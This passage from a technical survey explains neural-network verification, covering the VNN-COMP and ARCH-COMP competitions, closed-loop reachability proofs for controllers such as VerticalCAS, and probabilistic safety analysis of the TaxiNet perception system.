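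## What the verification competition shows about the proof tools

Developers usually test a new proof tool on networks they chose themselves. König found that the developers of several methods had called them state of the art, although nobody had compared the methods directly. Since 2020, researchers have tried to settle such claims with a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). It resembles a controlled experiment because the organisers fix the tasks, time limits and cost of the computer, and vary the tool.

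### The rules

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits usually total six hours or less. Networks use the ONNX file format, and properties use VNN-LIB, which describes what a counterexample would look like. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A team can choose 64 processor cores without a graphics processor, or fewer cores with one.

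A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. On each benchmark, the best tool scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, with a minimum of 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample and accept the violation only if the counterexample is valid. A tool is therefore penalised for a false proof only if a competitor finds a valid counterexample.

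Guessing can also pay. A tool that answers "the property holds" and is right with probability *p* can expect

10*p* − 150(1 − *p*)

points, which is positive if *p* is above 0.9375. SobolBox, an entrant from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, comes close to this strategy. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if those outputs are all acceptable. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it still got full marks on two benchmarks.

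### Results in 2026

Thirteen tools competed on the 24 benchmarks of the main track, according to Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 percent. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, came third with 1,814, and NeuralSAT, which uses a search method from SMT solvers, came fourth with 1,726. NNV came fifth with 1,150.

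α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, with 1,567 of 1,600 points, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported. The organisers drew the same technical lesson both times, which is that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound.

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, whereas the leading tools took years to develop. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but nobody has proved its code correct.

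The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the tasks. The instances in many benchmarks change from year to year, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counter­examples | Solved, 2026 | Solved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
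| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 100% | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% | 65% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 89% | 88% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 62% | 63% |
| Reduced YOLO object detector | – | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 92% | 85% |
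| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% | 96% |

### What the tools proved

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The first 45 queries appear to concern property 1, which had taken Reluplex days. PyRAT solved each of them in less than three seconds, though some of the speedup comes from faster hardware. The input sets are ranges of flight states and have the gaps described in the previous section.

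In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG16, a network that classifies photographs. In 2025 it found 17 proofs and one counterexample. Each property concerns small changes to a photograph, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the changes are. The proofs are of local robustness, so they cover only inputs very close to a few photographs.

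The YOLO task is closer to what a car needs, because the network has to locate objects as well as name them. It uses a version of the YOLOv2 detector whose main part is replaced with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. A property holds if, for every small change to a given image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances. The property allows extra boxes around objects that aren't there, and a car that brakes for those is also dangerous.

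The Lyapunov task concerns a network that steers a simulated drone. A Lyapunov function *V* assigns a number to each state of the drone, somewhat like energy. If *V* keeps falling wherever the drone starts within a region, the drone settles at its target. In each instance, a tool must determine whether the stability condition holds throughout a random ring of states, *c*₁ < *V*(*x*) < *c*₂. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved it for 68 rings and found violations in the other 12. No other tool proved it for any ring. Each proof covers every state in the ring, not only those close to a recorded flight. But the task models the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

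### Wrong answers

Five of the 13 tools had no recorded wrong answers in 2026. α,β-CROWN had one, as did CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich. NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, a first-time entrant, had 955. These totals also count counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes many of its failures to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples.

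The penalties for wrong answers changed the ranking. NeuralSAT solved 89 percent of the safeNLP instances but scored 0 on that benchmark because it gave 86 wrong answers. Without penalties it would have finished third. It had only five wrong answers in 2025, although both years' reports list the same version of its code. If the listing is right, much of the increase probably comes from the stricter checking of counterexamples.

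The organisers found in 2025 that rounding could make the same counterexample produce different outputs on different hardware, so they published two sets of scores, one with an exact check and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The exact check gave credit to contradictory answers. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN got credit for 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples, which covered all 1,080 instances, and SobolBox got credit for 795 proofs. At least 362 of SobolBox's proofs therefore contradicted a counterexample that also earned points. With the tolerance, SobolBox's wrong answers across the main track rose from 55 to 437, and NNV fell from first to last place on CIFAR-100.

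If the checker applies a tolerance to the inputs, it can accept a counterexample to a true property. The two-unit network from the previous section computes |*x*|, so *y* ≤ 1 for all *x* between −1 and 1. If the checker lets inputs exceed their limits by 0.0001, a tool can submit *x* = 1.00005, which gives *y* = 1.00005. The checker would accept this as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the property could lose 150 points.

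Since 2026, a counterexample's inputs must lie exactly within their limits. The organisers run the network on these inputs in a fixed software environment and check the outputs. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the outputs fall short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its 10 points, since rounding may explain the difference, but no other tool loses points. Contradictory answers can therefore still both score in borderline cases, and the organisers describe the rule as a compromise.

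### Hidden counterexamples

The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench to expose false proofs on hard instances. Its networks are simple and its tasks are artificial. The team gave some of them built-in counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. These attacks start from an input and repeatedly change it to bring the output closer to a violation.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18, and both tools received points for these proofs under the exact check. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT's wrong-answer count rose by exactly 12 and CORA's by exactly 18, so the proofs were almost certainly false.

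The 2026 edition had 60 instances. Five tools each proved 14 of them and no tool proved more, which suggests that the other 46 have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 and Vibecheck in 39, but PyRAT found them in only 7 and CORA in none. A failed search for counterexamples is therefore weak evidence that a property holds. CORA had no wrong answers on the benchmark this time. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer of the year on this benchmark, which its own team had designed, and lost first place there as a result.

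The vision transformer benchmark lacks such a safeguard. Its proposers removed most images for which an attack had found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, got the top score by reporting proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it proved only 35 CIFAR-100 instances, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and ten of its answers on other benchmarks were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition has no way to check whether ACT's transformer proofs are correct.

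### How far the tools lag behind perception networks

Several tools proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters. If scale means the number of parameters, this seems to contradict the National Academies' judgement that proof methods work at scales orders of magnitude below current perception networks. But the number of unstable units is a better measure of difficulty than the number of parameters, and a huge network may have few unstable units when only one pixel changes.

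By other measures the gap is still wide. A full-HD colour image has about 6.2 million values (1,920 × 1,080 × 3), roughly 770 times as many as the reduced YOLO network takes. The transformer task also uses reduced networks, with two or three layers, which classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, but these cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns of a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than a camera on a moving car shakes.

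Accuracy is a further obstacle. One benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to verify. Its proposer measured their certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change up to ε can alter the answer. For small photographs in ten classes, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, the better of two networks had 84 percent ordinary accuracy and 66 percent certified accuracy. At 8/255, the best figures were 58 and 35 percent. In the traffic-sign benchmark, two of the three networks classify more than 95 percent of ordinary German test images correctly, but no tool proved any robustness property, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties.

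The National Academies' judgement therefore still seems right for any network that could serve as a car's main detector. It does not apply to small networks with a few measured inputs, for which the leading tools now solve nearly every competition problem within minutes.

### What a shared benchmark does to a field

The competition has made the tools easier to compare and to use. Every entrant must read the same file formats and supply scripts that install it automatically, so an engineer can try several tools on one network. The 2026 version of the VNN-LIB format also lets engineers write properties that involve several networks, or several copies of one, and all benchmarks in the main track have adopted it. Competition results also expose bugs. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers in 2025 on a benchmark built from logic puzzles with known solutions. By 2026 it handled such problems in a separate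 mode that never reports a proof, and it gave no wrong answers.

The ranking is less useful to someone choosing a tool, because developers see the type of task in advance and tune their tools to it. Tuning to individual instances is somewhat harder, because the competition's website, VNN-COMP, asks proposers to generate instances from a random seed, and in 2025 teams had to fix their settings before the final test sets became public. In König's tests of untuned tools, BaDNB solved 2,332 of 2,500 problems about small colour photographs, and an earlier version of α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. On handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN solved the most, 2,247, but two other tools together solved all of those problems too.

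The participants also vote on the benchmarks, and one enters the main track if at least half of them want it. This gives them a reason to prefer tasks their tools can handle. Many also propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in 2026. This didn't decide the result, because α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or shared, on each of the other 17. The participants' influence on what the field studies is probably more important. Proposers adapt networks to what the tools can read, as they did with YOLO and the transformers. In one database application, the original system used one network to choose among several others. The tools could not handle this switch, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace them. A high share of solved instances therefore partly reflects these simplifications.

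Benchmarks also become less useful as tools improve. In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then bound propagation without splitting. It solved 46 percent of all main-track instances, including 149 of the 150 in a malware benchmark. That benchmark is therefore of little use for distinguishing good tools from basic ones. Instances that every tool fails to solve don't help to compare them either. Kaulen's benchmark of networks trained for verification deliberately mixes easy and hard instances. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties for up to 1,000 seconds each, grouped them by running time, and drew some instances from each group, including the group it had failed to solve. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63 percent of the benchmark's instances.

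Another remedy, ReluSplitter, makes old tasks harder without changing what the network computes. It replaces units that never switch state with units that do. For example, if *z* always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(*z*) is simply *z*, but the same value can also be written as

2 + ReLU(*z* − 2) − ReLU(2 − *z*)

and both of these units switch at *z* = 2. α,β-CROWN solved 78 percent of such instances in 2025 and all of a smaller set in 2026.

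In future years, the organisers plan to use known answers as the reference wherever they exist. They are also considering limits on tuning, stricter tests of soundness and benchmarks that track progress from year to year. In the longer term, they want to require a proof certificate whenever a tool reports that a property holds, so that a false proof would fail even if no competitor had found a counterexample.

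## Proofs about a network that controls a moving system

Most properties in the competition concern a network's output for one input at a time. A controller's outputs also affect its later inputs, so advice that is right at every instant can still lead to a collision. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) gives an example from VerticalCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot once a second to climb or descend. An aircraft is slightly below an intruder, so the system advises a descent. The pilot takes up to three seconds to react and is still climbing, so the aircraft rises above the intruder. The system now advises a climb, but the pilot has only just begun to follow the advice to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft nearly collide.

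A proof of safety therefore has to cover the closed loop. The state *x* lists the quantities that determine what happens next, such as position and speed. The controller π computes a command *u* = π(*x*), and the dynamics *f*, a model of the physics, give the state one step later:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*) = *f*(*x*, π(*x*))

In continuous time, *f* gives the state's rate of change instead. The network usually reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds, and its command stays constant between readings.

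### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis checks whether the reachable set contains an unsafe state. Computing the exact set is intractable for nonlinear systems with neural controllers, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes. Tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box or a zonotope.
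2. Bound the network's output over that shape, using the methods for a network on its own.
3. Apply the dynamics to every state and command within these bounds, and enclose the results in a new shape.
4. Check whether the new shape overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new shape.

If no shape overlaps the unsafe states before the time limit, the system is safe until then. An overlap does not prove that the system is unsafe, because the real system may be unable to reach the states in the overlap. Tools therefore also run simulations to look for a real violation.

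In continuous time, the third step must also cover the moments between commands. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) describes a method that alternates between bounding the network's output with CROWN and propagating the set through the dynamics with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error.

The main difficulty is that each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. Suppose *x* is a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, the dynamics are *x*′ = *x* + *u*, and the network computes

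*u* = −0.5·ReLU(*x*) + 0.5·ReLU(−*x*)

The network's output *u* equals −0.5*x*, so each step halves the vehicle's distance from the centre of the lane. If *x* starts between −1 and 1, then *u* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores only these two ranges must include the case where *x* = 1 and *u* = 0.5, although the network outputs −0.5 when *x* = 1. The tool's next set of positions therefore runs from −1.5 to 1.5, and the set grows by half at every step. If the lane ends at a distance of 2, the proof fails at the second step. After ten steps the set extends to about ±58, although the vehicle is within 0.001 of the centre.

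Zonotopes do better because they record how *u* depends on *x*. Over the starting range they give *u* = −0.5*x* to within 0.25, so the next set runs from −0.75 to 0.75. The set then shrinks by a quarter at each step, which is slower than the real system does but enough for a proof. Splitting the starting range into 20 equal pieces also helps, and even the cruder method then gives ±0.55 after one step. But 20 pieces along each of six dimensions would make 64 million boxes.

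Another remedy is to analyse several steps as one problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability, and calls the step-by-step version concrete. Symbolic reachability avoids drawing a new enclosure after every step, but the problem grows with each step included. For exact sets, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) relates the complexity to the total number of unstable ReLUs, which depends on the starting set, the network and the number of steps. Its method caps the complexity by replacing some units with the triangle approximation used in integer programming.

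Julian and Kochenderfer measured how much over-approximation can weaken a proof, using a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must rock back and forth to gain momentum. They divided all positions and speeds into 341,523 cells, found every command the network could give in each cell, and proved that the car reaches the top from any start. Then they added an error to the command, which is normally −1, 0 or 1. The proof still worked for errors up to 0.25. In simulations where the error always opposed the car, the car reached the top for any error below 0.5. They attribute part of this gap to over-approximation, which smaller cells could reduce.

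### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Engineers can avoid following the system step by step if they find a suitable function of its state. A Lyapunov function *V*, the energy-like quantity in the competition's drone task, shows that the system settles at a target state *x*\*. It must satisfy

*V*(*x*\*) = 0, and *V*(*x*) > 0 for every other *x*

*V*(*f*(*x*, π(*x*))) < *V*(*x*) for every *x* other than *x*\*

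A barrier function *B* shows that the system never reaches an unsafe state:

*B*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every starting state

*B*(*x*) > 0 for every unsafe state

*B*(*f*(*x*, π(*x*))) ≤ 0 whenever *B*(*x*) ≤ 0

The system starts where *B* is at most 0, and no step can take it out of that region. In the lane example, *V*(*x*) = *x*² works because each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value. If distances of 2 or more are unsafe, *B*(*x*) = |*x*| − 1.5 also works. Both arguments hold for unlimited time.

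For a complicated system, a suitable function is hard to guess, so engineers often train a second network to serve as *V* or *B*, sometimes together with the controller. Training can only enforce the inequalities at sampled states, and a proof tool has to check the rest. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to do this with α,β-CROWN. They combine the controller, the dynamics and the certificate into one function,

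*F*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) − *V*(*f*(*x*, π(*x*)))

and ask the tool to prove that *F* is positive throughout a box of states. The tool uses branch and bound, as it does for a network on its own, and can process tens of thousands of pieces of the box in parallel. Engineers can add any counterexamples to the training data and train again. A certificate that passes is valid however it was trained, but failure to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

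At the target *F* is exactly 0, so no tool can prove that it is positive there. In one example, Li and colleagues instead check that

*V*(*f*(*x*, π(*x*))) − *V*(*x*) + 0.1·*V*(*x*) < 10⁻⁶

As long as the system stays in the checked region, this makes *V* fall to about 10⁻⁵. That brings the system close to the target but doesn't prove that it settles exactly there.

The system might also leave the box and reach states where nobody has checked the inequality. Engineers therefore choose a number ρ and use the region inside the box where *V*(*x*) ≤ ρ. The tool has to show that, from every state in this region, *V* decreases and the next state is still in the box. A system that starts in this region then cannot leave it.

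### VerticalCAS in the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" that does not rank its entrants, tests tools on closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 tasks, which include a version of VerticalCAS. The system has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and three inputs: the intruder's altitude *h* relative to the aircraft, the aircraft's climb rate *v*, and the time τ until the two are no longer horizontally separated. The network for the previous advisory scores nine advisories, and the system issues the highest-scoring one.

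At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, τ is 25 seconds, and the aircraft is descending after a "clear of conflict" advisory. The requirement is that the vertical distance exceeds 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds. If the pilot accelerates upwards at *a*, the state one second later is

*h*′ = *h* − *v* − *a*/2,  *v*′ = *v* + *a*,  τ′ = τ − 1

The competition report contains some unit and sign errors. It lists advisories such as "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. Julian and Kochenderfer give the advisories in feet per minute, as do *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). The report gives no unit for the starting climb rates, but they must be in feet per second because the equations use one-second steps and express gravity in feet per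 second squared. The report also adds a second to τ at each step, whereas the original subtracts one.

The unit of the networks' climb-rate input is also unclear. Julian and Kochenderfer list it in feet per minute, but *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), which uses networks based on the VerticalCAS code repository, lists it in feet per second. Anyone repeating the task will need to check which unit the networks use.

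When the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot may accelerate upwards at *g*/4, 7*g*/24 or *g*/3, where *g* is 32.2 feet per second squared. Tools that cannot cover every choice may always use the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions, and their results agreed in every case. JuliaReach ran only the middle-value version and got the same results.

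| Initial climb rate | In feet per minute | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | −1,170 | proven (109 ft) | proven (105 ft) |
| −22.5 ft/s | −1,350 | proven (102 ft) | refuted (98 ft) |
| −25.5 ft/s | −1,530 | refuted (94 ft) | refuted (89 ft) |
| −28.5 ft/s | −1,710 | refuted (86 ft) | refuted (79 ft) |

The distances in brackets are a check calculated by hand, assuming that the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and that the network advises this climb every second. An aircraft descending at speed *s* with upward acceleration *a* loses *s*²/(2*a*) feet before it levels off. At 22.5 feet per second, it loses 27 feet with the middle response and 31 feet with the worst one, and this 4-foot difference is enough to change the answer.

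The "worst" response is the worst at each step but may not be the worst over the whole encounter, because a different acceleration could lead the network to give different advice. The proofs also cover only four exact climb rates.

A refuted case is also not a near mid-air collision, which VerticalCAS defines as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. When the aircraft breaks the 100-foot limit, about 20 seconds remain before horizontal separation is lost. The test ends with 15 seconds left, so it doesn't establish whether any of the eight cases ends in a near-collision.

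Julian and Kochenderfer's original analysis covers the whole encounter. They started 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, with the intruder up to 3,000 feet above or below and the aircraft climbing or descending at up to 2,500 feet per minute. They divided the states into 3.65 million cells, and Reluplex needed 175 processor-hours to find which advisories were possible in each. None of the states reachable at the end put the aircraft within 100 feet vertically of the intruder. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level and that the pilot responds at once with the expected acceleration. It fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to *g*/2, or may react three seconds late. With the late pilot, the proof holds again if the system may not reverse its advice more than once.

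### Other results from ARCH-COMP

Four tools attempted some or all of the 12 tasks in 2026. The table gives running times in seconds for some of their proofs. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead brakes | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds an altitude | 33 | 3,466 | undecided | – |
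| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | not proven | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its position and velocity can each start anywhere within ±0.4 along each of three axes. CROWN-Reach had to split this set of starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when every range was 100 times narrower, which reduces the set to a trillionth of its original volume.

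In the docking task, the spacecraft must stay within a speed limit that depends on its distance from the other spacecraft. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time", and it could neither prove nor disprove the requirement. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The narrow margin at the start probably contributes too, because at the nearest starting point the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396, so even a small overestimate of its speed crosses the limit. JuliaReach proved the requirement with the range of starting velocities halved.

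The two navigation controllers are the same size and must both avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Developers trained one on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster than the first, for which it had to split the set of starting states repeatedly. Choosing a suitable training method can therefore save far more computing time than switching between the two tools that verified both controllers.

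Some successes are narrower than the summary tables suggest. CORA's proof for balancing a pole on a cart covers only 40 percent of each starting range, or 2.6 percent of the volume of the full starting set. The controller updates 500 times in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that updating this often makes the bounds too loose for most tools.

The controller's update interval can also change the verification result. Three tools proved the requirement for a single pendulum whose controller updates every 0.05 seconds, while immrax refuted it because immrax models a controller that reacts continuously. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had already reported such disagreements on two tasks in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

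The competition's 2025 edition had five tools and the same 12 tasks. The returning tools solved essentially the same problems in 2026, though JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons, so progress on closed loops lags well behind progress on networks alone.

### What the proofs assume

A closed-loop proof depends on the model of the physics. Engineers can allow for errors in the model by adding a bounded disturbance to the dynamics, so that the reachable set accounts for every error within the bound. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) does this for a simplified linear model and proves that the disturbance covers the model's difference from the full equations. That difference can be calculated because both models are known, but the difference between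 the full equations and a real aircraft has to be measured. A larger bound makes the proof harder. If a hard limit on a pilot's behaviour is unrealistic, engineers can use a probability distribution instead. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* takes this approach for collision avoidance, but its guarantees depend on the assumed probabilities.

Most reachability proofs cover only a fixed period. With no time limit, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will ever reach a given state. A Lyapunov or barrier function can still prove that a particular system is stable or safe for all time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead starts from a logical proof that any controller obeying certain limits keeps the system safe, so a tool has to prove only that the network obeys those limits.

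The starting set is often small because large sets produce loose bounds. Splitting the starting set into pieces can extend a proof to a larger set, and the pieces can be checked in parallel, but their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that need splitting. VerticalCAS was manageable partly because it has only three numerical state variables. Training on sets of states, as was done for the navigation robot, reduces the number of pieces needed.

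These proofs usually assume that the controller knows the exact state. If a sensor's error has a known limit, a tool can bound the network's output over all possible readings. In the lane example, an error *e* of up to 0.1 changes the dynamics to *x*′ = 0.5*x* − 0.5*e*, and the vehicle is then guaranteed only to approach to within 0.1 of the centre. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) handles uncertain states by computing the worst outcome from each state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, verifies networks that have memory and can only partly observe their surroundings, including against requirements with no time limit. A controller that estimates its position from camera images is harder to verify, because nobody has a reliable limit on the error for every image it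 might receive.

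## Proof when the requirement cannot be fully written down

Engineers cannot give a proof tool the requirement "detect every pedestrian", because no known formula over pixel values picks out the images that contain one. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and nobody would then need the network. Some images don't even have a single correct answer, because two people label them differently, and no training can remove the resulting error. What engineers can write down is a limit on the average error in use, which Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define as

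Σ *O*(*x*) · [*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)]

Here *O*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in the operational profile, *N*(*x*) is the network's answer, *f*(*x*) is the correct answer, and the bracket is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Testers can estimate this sum from labelled samples, but a proof tool can't bound it, because *f* exists only as a collection of labels. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that guarantees for learned components will have to be statistical. Developers of conventional software can aim for a program with no faults, but a network's failures are too easy to find for that goal to be plausible.

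Requirements for a whole vehicle are easier to write. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety rules concern objects, positions and timing, not pixels. "The aircraft stays on the taxiway" can be written as an inequality on one number. Engineers can try to prove the inequality if they can describe the perception network's errors in a form a proof can use.

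### TaxiNet: putting a model in place of the camera

The taxiing network described at the start is based on TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system. It has 24 layers, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. Boeing requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

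One way to analyse such a system is to train a second network to imitate the camera. In 2022 Sydney Katz and colleagues (not the Katz of Reluplex) trained a generator to produce a plausible runway image from an aircraft's position and heading, plus a few random numbers. Connecting the generator to the control network gives one larger network with only a few numeric inputs, which reachability tools can handle. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway for every image the generator can produce. But a real camera may produce images that the generator cannot, and Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues note in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) that this approach has no soundness proof.

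Păsăreanu and colleagues instead removed the camera and the network from the analysis and kept only a record of the network's mistakes. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it gave each answer for each true state. Developers call such a table a confusion matrix. This is the one for heading:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
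|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. At each step the model draws an estimated position and heading from the tables, the controller chooses to go straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves accordingly. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of the paths that lead to an error. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, and a run over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

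The first few steps can be calculated by hand from the published probabilities. An aircraft on the centre line and heading straight should keep going straight, but errors in the two estimates make the controller turn right 27 percent of the time and left 12 percent. After a mistaken right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right, and the chance that the controller turns right again is 3.7 percent. The chance of exceeding 35 degrees within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1 percent. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three steps, and the chance of leaving within three is 0.9 percent. These probabilities would be far too high for a certified aircraft, but TaxiNet is experimental, and the model is so coarse that one wrong turn moves the aircraft a whole band sideways.

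Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a run-time check on the network. They extracted rules that tend to predict large errors from the activity of its later units, and had the system take a new picture whenever a rule matched. The check passed 82.1 percent of the test images, and TaxiNet's accuracy on these was somewhat higher (76 against 70 percent for heading). Repeating the hand calculation with the new tables gives a 0.43 percent risk of exceeding 35 degrees within two steps and a 0.40 percent risk of leaving the taxiway within three. The check therefore more than halves both risks, as long as the system eventually gets a picture that passes.

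These numbers depend on the images being a representative sample of what the camera will see, and on the distribution not shifting. They are also estimated from a limited number of images. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but a true error rate of 0.14 percent would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool that computes confidence intervals for the final probability. Within a two-hour limit, however, it could only handle a horizon of four steps, and they had to leave out transitions that never occurred in the data.

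The Markov chain also assumes that the error at each step is independent, which is probably its least realistic assumption. If glare on the tarmac causes an error in one picture, it will probably cause one in the next. The run-time check has the same problem. If the pictures were independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.179⁵, or about 1 in 5,400, but pictures taken moments apart look nearly the same, so the true chance is probably higher.

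### Separate tables for light and dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) address part of this problem in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They found that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. A single table made from both would overstate the error rate in bright images and understate it in dark ones. Suppose half of all runs are in the dark and an accident requires two wrong estimates in a row. The pooled error rate is 27.4 percent, which suggests a risk of 0.274² = 7.5 percent. With separate rates, the risk is the average of 0.0875² and 0.4613², which is 11 percent. The pooled model underestimates the risk because it spreads the errors evenly when they cluster in the dark.

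Watson and colleagues therefore build one Markov chain for each condition and join them. For each stretch of taxiway, a vector **b** gives the probability of an error from every possible starting state, and a matrix **A** gives the probabilities of the states in which the aircraft ends the stretch. For two stretches in sequence, the error probabilities are

**b** = **b**₁ + **A**₁**b**₂

The aircraft either fails in the first stretch, or survives it and fails in the second from wherever it ended up. Splitting the route this way makes long routes quick to analyse. A linear program can find the worst starting distribution, and further rules bound the risk when the order of the conditions is unknown. But an expert still has to list the conditions and collect images of each, and the result does not cover a condition missing from the list, such as snow.

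### Contracts

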